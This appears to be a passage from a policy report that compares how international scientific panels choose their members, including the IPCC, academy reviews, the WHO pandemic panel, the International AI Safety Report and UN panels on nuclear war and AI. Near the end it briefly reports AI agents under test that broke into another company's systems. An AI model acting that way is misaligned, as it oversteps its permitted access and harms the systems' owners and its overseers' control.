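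Goodman raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987, in Villach, Austria, and Bellagio, Italy. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade, but several members of the group were too busy to have much say in the workshops held in its name. In a recollection on the Environmental Defense Fund's website, a participant suggests that the group's main accomplishment was perhaps to provide "official auspices". The group last met in 1990, the year the IPCC published its first report.

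Historians disagree about why governments wanted a different body. Agrawala traces it to a compromise within the US government in 1986, when Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, was pressing for a climate treaty. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not written the Villach report. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were open to a treaty but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first, and the White House was glad that this would delay a treaty. An intergovernmental panel suited all of them. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had the talks on the ozone layer.

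Allan (2014) repeats the view that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over a process that UNEP and activist scientists had been driving. *Origin and Design*, a chapter in a 2022 Cambridge book on the IPCC, also considers control a likely American motive, but it gives another reason that had little to do with the United States. Bolin told a colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

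The WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body by early June 1987, before the Villach and Bellagio workshops that September and November. The workshops' bold proposals therefore cannot have alarmed governments into the original decision to replace the group, though they may have influenced how governments shaped the IPCC in 1988.

The remaining explanations are compatible. American officials could have wanted control while poorer countries wanted representation, and a panel of states offered some of each. ICSU did not press for a place. According to Agrawala, it was more interested in research than in policy, and as a non-governmental body it did not fit the American proposal.

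The group's fate is weak evidence against academy nomination, because ICSU chose only a third of the members and a group selected by ministers would also have struggled without money or a duty to report. Bolin's remark is stronger evidence against it, because three organisations had picked six eminent men without asking any country for names, and a government that had never heard of the group had no particular reason to accept its advice.

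### The 2010 review of the IPCC

In 2010 the IPCC's credibility was in doubt after critics found the Himalayan glacier error and other mistakes. Governments, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair turned to the InterAcademy Council, now part of the IAP, for an outside review of the panel's procedures. The council's board consisted mainly of presidents of national academies. The TWAS Newsletter (2011), from an academy for developing countries that sat on that board, attributes the choice partly to the academies' merit-based membership.

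The InterAcademy Council invited academies around the world to nominate candidates, and its board chose twelve. The council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director* describes the work and gives dates.

| Date in 2010 | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | UN and IPCC announce the request | 0 |
| 24 March | Academies receive the call for names | 14 |
| 28 April | Board approves the twelve members | 49 |
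| 14 May | Committee meets for the first time | 65 |
| 1 August | Committee completes its draft | 144 |
| 7 August | Twelve outside reviewers have sent comments | 150 |
| 30 August | Committee presents its report | 173 |

Choosing the members took five weeks from the call for names. The board already existed and could approve the list without a vote of governments. Staff came on loan from the US academies, the Royal Society and the Dutch academy, so the committee did not have to recruit a secretariat. The task was also narrow enough for twelve people to complete in a summer. They studied the procedures of one organisation, with the help of more than 400 interviews. A committee of that size could not assess the science of pandemics, nuclear war and AI in the same time. The outside reviewers had five days to comment, which is very little for a report that would affect the IPCC's work for years.

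Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee. Roseanne Diab of South Africa was vice-chair, and the other members included scientists from Brazil, China, India, Malaysia and Mexico. Three of the twelve members were women, and four members worked at American universities, including Manabe and the Mexican chemist Mario Molina.

Presenting the report in New York, Shapiro called the IPCC's assessment process a success overall, while the committee recommended fundamental changes to its management (United Nations' *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council* (2010)). In October the IPCC's member governments adopted recommendations on openness, the use of non-peer-reviewed literature, stating uncertainty and communication. They sent the management proposals to working parties, and a conflict-of-interest policy followed. Governments had good reason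 to act quickly because they needed to restore trust in a panel they already ran. They might have responded more slowly to a report that recommended spending money on a new danger.

### How independent academies are

UNEP paid for the 2010 review of the IPCC under a $950,000 contract, and the WMO and seven governments, including those of Britain and the United States, also contributed, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). UNEP and the WMO had founded the IPCC, so they were funding a review of their own panel. The council's board, rather than any sponsor, had the vote on the report, and the review committee criticised the IPCC's management despite this funding.

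The ISC also depends partly on public funds. It lists France, its host country, among its main supporters, along with its members' dues. It has also received money from the Australian and New Zealand governments, the US National Science Foundation and the Swedish aid agency. Because it has many donors, losing any single grant need not stop its work. But many of the academies that pay dues depend on government grants, so the dues are a less diverse source of funding than they appear.

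Some academies belong to the state. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports to China's cabinet, and in 2010 its president, Lu Yongxiang, was co-chair of the InterAcademy Council and a vice-chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. The president of the Turkish academy also sat on the council's board. In 2011 the Turkish government issued a decree that removed the academy's power to choose most of its new members, and many members resigned to found a private academy. If Turkey's academy nominates somebody for a panel today, the panel cannot assume that the state had no part in the choice.

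Academies may also choose government officials, so it is hard to tell from an academy's nomination whom the nominee works for. Zakri Abdul Hamid, one of the twelve members of the 2010 committee, was science adviser to Malaysia's prime minister, and M. G. K. Menon of SCOPE's steering committee worked at India's Planning Commission. Both served as individual experts, and their knowledge of government was probably useful.

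Academies may be less independent of one another than of governments. Goverdhan Mehta sat on the 2010 committee and was an observer on the board that appointed it. Two members of that board, Ralph Cicerone and Kurt Lambeck, monitored the peer review before the board approved the report's release. Some of the same scientists also appear over the decades. Golitsyn worked on the SCOPE study and sat on the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, Manabe sat on that group and on the 2010 committee, and the chemist Paul Crutzen helped to steer the SCOPE study and later reviewed the 2010 draft. All three were outstanding scientists, which can explain their selection, but the overlap suggests that academies nominate people their members already know, much as IPCC bureaus favour former authors.

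That circle has been mostly male and rather old. All 19 of the InterAcademy Council's board members for 2010 were men, according to its annual report. A survey by the IAP, the ISC and a partner organisation found that women made up about 17% of academy members in 2020. Academies also elect members for life after long careers, which raises the average age. Older scientists have some advantages on a panel, because retired professors have more time and no employer to fear. But a committee of them may know little about a field as young as AI safety. The ISC has recently opened its membership to young academies everywhere, which gives it another source of candidates.

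Science academies also cover subjects unevenly. They mainly elect natural scientists, and few have many specialists in military strategy or the handling of dangerous microbes in commercial laboratories. Small countries may have no academy. The Pacific islands gained a regional one only in 2024, with the ISC's help. A panel that took names only from national academies would have had no obvious nominator for a scientist from the Marshall Islands, where the effects of nuclear explosions are part of national history.

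The US National Academies are private and have stronger legal protection than most academies, but they relied on federal contracts for much of their income. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of these contracts, and the academies dismissed staff. That August they began a study of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger Americans, because the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to withdraw its official finding that they do. The academies paid for the study from their own endowment and published it in September, within about six weeks. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, opened an inquiry into the study before it appeared. The government did not stop the academies from choosing the committee or publishing its conclusions, but the agency still withdrew its finding in February 2026. The endowment can pay for a few such studies but could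 hardly replace the lost contracts.

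## Commissions whose chairs choose the members

In a chair-selected commission, an official appoints one or two chairs, who choose the other members. An academy needs a board and a list of candidates before it can form a committee, but the official needs neither.

A commission whose chair chooses the members can also be a mandated panel, because "mandated" describes where a panel gets its authority, not how its members are chosen. Governments asked for two of the three bodies compared here with the IPCC, but had much less influence over their membership and reports than over the IPCC's.

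| | IPCC | Brundtland Commission | Pandemic panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Two UN organisations | UN General Assembly | Head of the WHO, at its member states' request | British government, with other countries' support |
| Who picks the members or authors | A bureau that governments elect | Chair and vice-chair | Two co-chairs | Chair |
| Who must approve the text | Governments | The commission | The panel | Chair |
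| What follows the first report | Another assessment cycle | Nothing: the commission ended | Campaigning by some members | New editions |

### The Brundtland Commission

*Process of preparation of the Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000*, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 1983, set the rules for choosing this commission. The Secretary-General was to appoint a chair and a vice-chair after consulting governments and the head of the UN Environment Programme. The Assembly wanted both to have made policy at the highest level and to be able to attract attention to the work. The chair and vice-chair would then choose the members, at least half of them from developing countries.

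The Secretary-General picked Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, as chair. The United Nations' *Gro Harlem Bruntland appointed Chairman of Special Commission on Environmental Perspective* (1983) is dated only four days after the resolution, so the Secretary-General had probably done most of the consulting before the vote. Mansour Khalid, a former foreign minister of Sudan, became vice-chair. Twelve of the twenty members came from developing countries, a larger share than among the current IPCC report's authors. A chair can therefore assemble a geographically broad commission, at least if governments set a quota.

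The members had less varied careers. They included Zimbabwe's finance minister, Indonesia's environment minister, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency and a few scientists. Brundtland had also served with one of them, the Commonwealth's secretary-general Shridath Ramphal, on a similar earlier commission on disarmament, led by Olof Palme of Sweden.

A committee of government representatives told the commission at the start which subjects they hoped it would consider, and the Assembly expected the commission to share its early conclusions with that committee. But governments would approve only a separate document, the Environmental Perspective, which they would write drawing on the commission's report. They did not need to negotiate over the report itself because it could not bind them.

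The commission used this freedom in its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*. It treated poverty and environmental damage as one problem, and defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. It also called nuclear war the gravest danger to the environment, although the Assembly's suggested terms of reference did not mention weapons. A panel that needed every nuclear-armed state's consent would have had trouble publishing that claim.

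In December 1987 the General Assembly adopted its own Environmental Perspective and asked governments to take account of the commission's report. No government had to accept the report, but it helped bring about the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, and its definition of sustainable development has since appeared in treaties and national laws. Ministers with opposite policies can both claim to support sustainable development, because the definition does not specify how much forest to keep or how much coal to burn. The wide use of the term is therefore better evidence that the commission changed how governments described the problem than that it changed what they did.

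### The pandemic panel

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization asked for an independent evaluation of the response to Covid-19. In July the organisation's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, named Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as co-chairs. He proposed that they select the other members, according to Health Policy Watch's *Independent Panel To Evaluate Global COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Including WHO’s Actions*. SABC News' *Liberia’s Sirleaf to co-lead panel to evaluate global COVID-19 response* reports that the co-chairs were also to choose their own secretariat, and that Tedros had consulted member states widely before choosing them.

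The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2020) announced eleven more members on 3 September, bringing the total to thirteen. All thirteen came from different countries, but only four were physicians. Several of the others had been ministers or senior officials, including the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo and the former British foreign secretary David Miliband.

These members were suited to judging how governments and the WHO had behaved, because they could question a health minister as equals. The co-chairs told reporters that they would ask "hard questions" and had been assured of access to the WHO's records (Reuters, *Members named to panel probing WHO's virus response*, 2020). But the thirteen members could not have assessed how easily someone might engineer a virus, which a cross-hazard panel would have to do.

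Some of the members already knew one another from similar work. Clark, Zedillo and the French physician Michel Kazatchkine all belonged to the Global Commission on Drug Policy, a private group that campaigns for drug law reform. Kazatchkine and another member, Mark Dybul, had each run the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. All of them were well qualified for the panel, but the chairs would have been less likely to think of a health official from a country where no former president sits on international commissions.

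A commission also depends heavily on how its leaders behave in public. Almost as soon as Tedros announced the panel, one co-chair condemned the American handling of the disease, according to The National's *WHO launches global pandemic response probe*. President Trump had started to withdraw the United States from the WHO that same week, and the remark allowed his officials to argue that the panel had reached a verdict before it had members. The same remark from one of the IPCC's 664 authors would have harmed the IPCC much less.

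### Whether the appointing official's preferences reach the members

A sceptic could say that a chair's freedom to choose members mostly serves whoever appointed the chair. Many people help to nominate and select the IPCC's authors, so one official's preferences have limited effect. But if a single official appoints a chair who then fills every other seat, that one appointment shapes the whole body. The official doesn't need to give the chair instructions, only to know what a candidate thinks and which colleagues she is likely to choose.

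The pandemic panel is a good test of this argument because Tedros appointed the people who would judge his own organisation. He said he could not imagine "two more strong-minded, independent leaders", according to The Bush Chicken's *Former President Sirleaf Promises Impartiality in WHO’s Independent Review*, but an official would say much the same about anyone he had appointed. The panel's findings are better evidence, because they should have spared the WHO criticism if the sceptic is right.

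The panel criticised the WHO in its main report, of May 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, when its emergency committee first met, rather than on 30 January. It proposed that directors-general serve a single seven-year term, so that they would not depend on governments for re-election. Tedros was then eligible for a second five-year term, which governments gave him in 2022. The panel also criticised governments. It called February 2020 a lost month, and found that the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, although one of its members, the physician Zhong Nanshan, had advised the Chinese government on the outbreak.

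Other recommendations suited the WHO quite well. The panel wanted member states to pay the WHO higher dues and to let it investigate outbreaks without waiting for permission. Co-chairs appointed by a finance minister who thought the WHO wasteful might have asked whether a different organisation should do part of its job. Tedros's choice of co-chairs may therefore have made some conclusions unlikely without softening the criticism. This case is not enough to tell whether it did, because reviewers of the WHO's response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic had also wanted it to have more money.

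The circumstances also favoured independence. Member states had asked for the review and were going to read it, so Tedros could not quietly drop it. Sirleaf and Clark had already led their countries and did not need another post from him. A mid-career chair whose laboratory relied on grants from the appointing official would have had more reason to avoid offending that official.

Governments adopted only some of the proposals of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel asked for member states' dues to cover two-thirds of the WHO's core budget, and in 2022 member states agreed to raise them gradually to half. It wanted a pandemic convention within six months, but governments took until May 2025 to adopt one, and several heads of government had been calling for such a treaty before the panel reported. Governments did not create the council of national leaders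 that the panel wanted by the autumn after it reported. Some of the panel's members still campaign for its reforms, which keeps the proposals in front of ministers but would make them less convincing as neutral judges of the next outbreak.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain combined a powerful chair with experts nominated by countries. In November 2023 it commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of research on the most advanced AI (UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023)). The countries at its AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park agreed to support the work. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the IPCC had inspired the idea and that every country had committed to nominate experts (UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)).

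Those nominees form an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts but does not write the report. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. If the panel's members cannot agree, he decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

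States mostly gave their seats to officials. A July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* names 31 people, at least 17 of whom worked for a ministry, a public agency or an international organisation. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. If governments had chosen the report's writers the same way, half of them could have been officials.

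Bengio led 33 writers on the second edition, published in February 2026. They include researchers at small non-profits such as Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Few ministries or science academies would have thought of them. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an institution for 31 of the writers, 30 of whom work at one in Europe or North America. The other works at Concordia AI, based in Beijing. The 24 senior advisers are a little more varied, with four at universities in Brazil, Chile and China.

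The pool of contributors is also small. Five organisations that employ writers, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were among the civil society groups that reviewed the draft. But Bengio, who had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, also recruited two Princeton researchers known for doubting such predictions, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser.

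The chair's authority over the scope gave the second edition a clearer focus. After consultations, the team limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The team could also publish two shorter updates in late 2025 without waiting for thirty governments to agree on a text.

Governments could just as easily withdraw their support. The United States had a nominee in 2025 and commented on drafts of the second edition, but it did not back the final version. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, American delegates could have delayed the summary. Bengio published without them, so the text was not weakened, but the report lost the support of the country where most leading AI companies are based.

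The report's influence on other governments is hard to see so far. It was meant to inform the AI summit in Delhi that February. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how the summit turned from safety towards AI adoption and economic development. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* says that Antonio Krüger, a German member of the advisory panel, cited the report when he called for a national AI safety institute in Germany. The British government expects panel members to promote the findings at home, so Krüger's appeal shows that the arrangement works as planned, but the appeal is not yet a decision by the German government.

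Britain seems to have influenced the report's scope more than its conclusions. The writers had full discretion over the content, but they justified their narrower scope partly by citing the declaration that Britain had negotiated at Bletchley. Britain also runs most of the secretariat from its AI Security Institute. In 2025 it promised to continue until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Until they agree, a British minister could stop the series by reassigning a few civil servants.

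Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's own AI panel, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The General Assembly appointed that panel's forty members, so he could not choose them. But he helped to lead both reports, which is worth remembering when they agree.

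## Open calls with appointment by the United Nations

In an open call, an appointing authority publishes its criteria, accepts applications from individuals as well as nominations from governments, and chooses among the candidates. The UN has recently filled two panels on catastrophic hazards this way, one on nuclear war and one on AI. Candidates for the AI panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, could apply without a nomination by submitting an application form and a short CV. The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members of the nuclear war panel himself, whereas the 40 members of the AI panel also needed a vote of the General Assembly.

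### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

Scientists who study nuclear weapons spent almost a decade asking for this panel. Zia Mian of Princeton University told Inter Press Service that his programme began seeking a General Assembly study in 2015. In 2023 the scientific advisory group of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Mian co-chairs, also recommended one. Ireland and New Zealand then introduced a resolution as part of a coalition of 48 countries, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

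Britain, France and Russia voted against the panel and China voted for it, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. The charity's count of 144 states in favour, including eight NATO members, probably comes from the committee vote before the final one.

According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the call for nominations to the panel opened on 3 February 2025 and closed on 1 March. Governments could nominate people in a diplomatic note, and universities and other scientific institutions could do so by letter. Institutions' nominees also had to fill in an application form, which anyone could submit without a sponsor, and so without telling their government. Applicants needed a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications and ten years' experience in one of seven fields, from radiation studies to applied economics. A retired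 officer who had planned nuclear strikes might know better than any physicist which cities would burn, but he could not apply without a doctorate and publications.

António Guterres appointed the members on 17 July. He chose them for their scientific expertise while ensuring impartiality and a balance of regions and sexes, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. He also drew on recommendations from "relevant agencies" of the UN system. The announcement does not name these agencies or give the number of candidates.

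It also lists the members' posts but not their nationalities. Five of the 21 worked in nuclear-armed states, three in the United States and one each in Britain and China, not counting a visiting scientist at the WHO's cancer agency in Lyon, France. Manvendra Dubey is a senior scientist at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, and Zhao Wuwen works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's. Nobody worked for a Russian or French institution, so readers cannot tell from the list whether Russia and France, which both opposed the panel, have nationals on it. Georgiy Stenchikov, now an emeritus professor in Saudi Arabia, once headed a department at the Soviet academy of sciences, where he studied the climatic effects of nuclear war.

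Britain voted against the panel, but Andrew Haines of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine was still appointed to it. If the seats had belonged to states, as they do in UNSCEAR, Britain could have left its seat empty. Dubey presumably still needs his laboratory's permission to serve.

An open call tends to attract people who already care about the subject, and some of them have campaigned on it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war* lists Sébastien Philippe as a member of the advisory group that recommended the study, which was set up under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Friederike Friess as a member of the treaty's scientific network. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb as a small child, is a vice-president in Japan of International Physicians for the Prevention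 of Nuclear War, and Haines sat on its council in 1985.

Tomonaga became co-deputy chair at the first meeting, in September 2025. Afterwards he told reporters that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The panel had barely begun to study whether this was true. Governments that opposed the panel could quote the remark against its report, whatever it concludes. But few people know as much as Tomonaga about what radiation does to survivors over a lifetime, so excluding people like him would reduce the panel's expertise.

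The announcement of the new panel's members describes none of them as a crop scientist, although famine was among the main dangers in the SCOPE study and the panel's mandate includes agriculture. Two members specialise in animal nutrition and one in supply chains. The panel can consult crop scientists, and its mandate encourages it to seek outside views, but consulted experts have no say in the conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell whether too few crop scientists applied or the UN preferred other candidates.

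The panel must write one report, due in 2027. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, addressed the Assembly's First Committee in October 2025. As of March 2026, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had posted her remarks on the panel's web page, but no findings.

### The UN panel on artificial intelligence

The AI panel's call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates had to apply in English for an unpaid three-year post, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. Applications came from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. With about 65 applications for each seat, fewer than 2% succeeded, compared with 18% of nominations for the current IPCC report.

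The call was not equally open everywhere. In Algeria, the University of Setif told researchers in its *Call for Applications* to complete a "national validation step" by submitting their files to their own institution before applying to the UN. The UN's instructions included no such step. An Algerian researcher could presumably have ignored it, but someone who needed the university's goodwill might not have risked it. Governments and universities can therefore still try to control who applies, though they cannot stop an application from reaching the UN.

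The UN General Assembly limited the panel to two members per nationality or affiliation and barred employees of the UN system. It required candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including professional and personal ones, when they applied, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. Members also have the status of UN "experts on mission". In that role, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

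The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the rules allow. Companies in China and the United States develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, so the limit restricts the panel's access to people from the two countries with the most expertise in them. The limit is less restrictive in practice because it is based on nationality. A citizen of Senegal or Iran who works at an American university does not count towards the American limit.

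The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members did not have to endorse every point. This allowed 40 people to publish quickly, but readers cannot see who disagreed about what. The rules for Bengio's earlier report would have let them see this.

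Although it needed consensus, the panel warned that AI's capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that the gap could lead to catastrophic outcomes. On 21 September it released a shorter brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). No government had to approve the brief, so American delegates could not contest its wording about an American company.

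The panel needs governments' money. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources. When a reporter asked how the UN could do so when it was running out of cash, Guterres said he was sure that funding would be found for a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. Spain had also helped to get the founding resolution through the Assembly. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to protect the panel from its hosts' influence.

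### Who filters the applicants, and how openly

| | Nuclear-war panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who could propose candidates | Governments, scientific institutions and the candidates themselves | Governments and the candidates themselves |
| Candidates per seat | No figure in the announcement | About 65 |
| Who reviewed them | Unnamed UN agencies | Three named UN bodies |
| Who drew up the final list | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
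| Who appointed the members | Secretary-General | General Assembly |

Reading all 2,600 applications once, at ten minutes each, would take a reviewer more than 430 hours, so most of the filtering has to happen before the Secretary-General sees any names. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies were responsible for this work. In the IPCC, by contrast, scientists elected by governments read the CVs.

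UN officials have less reason than an IPCC bureau to favour former colleagues, which might help newcomers. But they may find it harder to judge which of two machine-learning researchers does better work, and could rely on prizes and famous employers instead. The three organisations that helped to choose the panel's members now also provide staff for its secretariat, which the head of the digital office coordinates. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, but reviewers may still have preferred candidates who seemed easy to work with.

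Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, Newsday reported. The complaint has some merit. The UN published its criteria, named the reviewing bodies and gave the number of applicants, which is more than it announced about the nuclear-war panel, but outsiders cannot check how it applied the criteria. Although the IPCC's working groups broke down their nominees by region and sex, the FAQ does not do this for the applicants, so nobody can calculate whether African candidates or women had a fair chance.

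It also does not show how many applicants had a government's support. The Assembly asked for "due consideration" of governments' nominees, which could mean anything from a tie-break to a reserved share of the seats. Publishing the success rates of candidates with and without such support would show how much it counted, without embarrassing anyone the UN turned down.

### What an Assembly vote on names adds or risks

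Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly approved them eight days later by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The votes in favour came from a majority of the UN's 193 members, including Russia, China and most American allies, but 72 states did not take part. Governments had voted only on whether to create the nuclear-war panel, not on its members.

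The vote gives the AI panel's members a mandate that appointment by one official would not. A government that voted for them will find it harder to dismiss them as the Secretary-General's friends. Governments could also make public requests at the meeting. According to a UN summary, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion.

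The vote was a much weaker check on individual members. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, alleging that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. A vetting procedure should examine possible conflicts of interest like this one. But the Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could only accept Neznamov or withhold its support from all 40, and it abstained. Separate votes on each name would have been worse, because a large bloc could then have removed any scientist it disliked. A public comment period, like the three weeks the US National Academies allow on a provisional committee, would deal with such objections better, because the UN could investigate them before the list became final.

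A vote on appointments also gives opponents another chance to object to the panel itself. The Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later, the United States used the vote on the panel's members to state its "strong objection" to the panel, which it called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection did not remove the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, because their seats did not depend on their government's support, but it ended the Assembly's consensus on the panel before the panel had met.

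The vote may also have influenced how Guterres drew up the list. A Secretary-General who needs a majority has reason to drop a candidate who would offend a large group of states, and to spread the seats across as many countries as possible. There is no evidence that Guterres dropped anyone for this reason, and his list included an Iranian, an Israeli and the Russian to whom Ukraine objected. The 40 members had 37 nationalities, as one would expect if the list had to win votes, but the resolution's demand for geographical balance could have produced much the same result.

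Governments will get further opportunities to intervene. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review in 2027, when the panel is also due to present its next annual report. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the UN will have to reappoint members or replace the whole panel at once.

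## Independence and conflict-of-interest rules

"Independence" can mean at least four things, and a panel can have some without the others. For example, a member of the UN's AI panel who takes no instructions and owns no shares in an AI company still has some reason to please whoever draws up the next list if she wants a second term in 2029. Members are free from instructions if no government or employer tells them what to conclude, and free from financial interest if they cannot gain or lose money from a finding. They are independent of their nominator if they do not owe their seat, or the next one, to somebody who cares about the result. They are free from a veto over the text if nobody outside the panel can stop them publishing what they found.

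| Way of choosing | Instructions | Financial interest | Nominator's favour | Veto over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nomination (IPCC) | Authors write as experts, but employers may press them | Disclosure form | Spread over governments, observers and bureau members | Governments approve the summary |
| State delegation (UNSCEAR) | A government can instruct its delegates | Outsiders cannot see the checks | One government decides | The delegates approve the text |
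| Academy nomination | Usually none, unless the state controls the academy | Disclosure to the academy | Spread over colleagues, who may prefer people they know | Usually none |
| Chair-selected commission | Usually none | Depends on what the chair requires | One chair decides | Usually none |
| Open call (UN AI panel) | Members promise to accept none | Disclosure on applying, with updates | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly votes | None |

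Financial conflicts of interest depend least on how a panel chooses its members, because any panel can require a disclosure form. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, for example, applies to panels whose candidates come from all its member academies, and it warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a fully competent panel. However, a disclosure form cannot remove a delegate's obligation to her ministry.

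UN bodies also differ in who controls the text. Day, Dunton and Hamel (2026), in *Governing with Evidence*, contrast the IPCC, where governments approve what scientists have written, with the WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In those two agencies, technical committees make the final judgment on the quality of the evidence, and governments vote on the standards that follow from it.

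### How a conflict-of-interest policy works

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a review by the InterAcademy Council. The reviewers had pointed to the rules of the US academies as a model. According to a background paper posted by the IPCC (2018), the reviewers suggested distinguishing strong opinions from conflicts of interest, and asking how far an author would be judging her own work or her employer's.

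The IPCC (2024) now defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. Past interests that can no longer affect behaviour do not count. An author who might some day apply for a job at an oil company has a current interest only after applying.

Before they start work, IPCC authors fill in a confidential form about their jobs, grants, investments, patents and other activities. The bureau of their working group reads the form and asks them about any concerns. An author can then resolve a conflict by, for instance, selling shares or staying out of the discussions it affects. An author whose conflict can't be resolved normally cannot take part, but can appeal to a conflict-of-interest committee made up of the IPCC's elected Executive Committee and two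 legal experts from its parent organisations. This committee also checks candidates for the bureau before governments vote, and can bar them from standing.

The only exception is that the committee may let an author stay despite an unresolved conflict if her contribution is unique and the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it.

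The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, which is a strongly held view, such as a hydrologist's conviction that large dams do more harm than good. She has no conflict unless she stands to gain personally, and the remedy for her bias is to put people who disagree with her on the same team. Some distinction is necessary, since most people who have studied a subject for twenty years have opinions about it. But the IPCC draws it inconsistently. Its general definition of a conflict covers any interest that could impair objectivity, while its paragraph on bias ties a conflict to "a direct and material gain". An author whose minister might dismiss her over an unwelcome finding meets the general definition, but keeping her job does not fit easily into the narrower one.

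The biodiversity platform, IPBES, adopted much of this wording. Under its *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures*, one committee reviews every author's form, whereas in the IPCC the bureau that picked an author also judges her conflicts. The IPBES committee should therefore be more independent of authors, but it is less independent of governments because the bureau picks five of the committee's nine members from people nominated by member countries. IPBES makes no exception for unique contributions, and its form has only three questions.

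The WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* address government influence more directly, barring members from requesting or receiving instructions from any government or outside authority. Members must also disclose possible conflicts of interest, and under WHO guidelines every expert is also asked about work for the tobacco industry, whatever the subject. According to Day and colleagues, the WHO can then limit an expert's part in the discussion, exclude her from voting, or publish her interests alongside the finished guideline.

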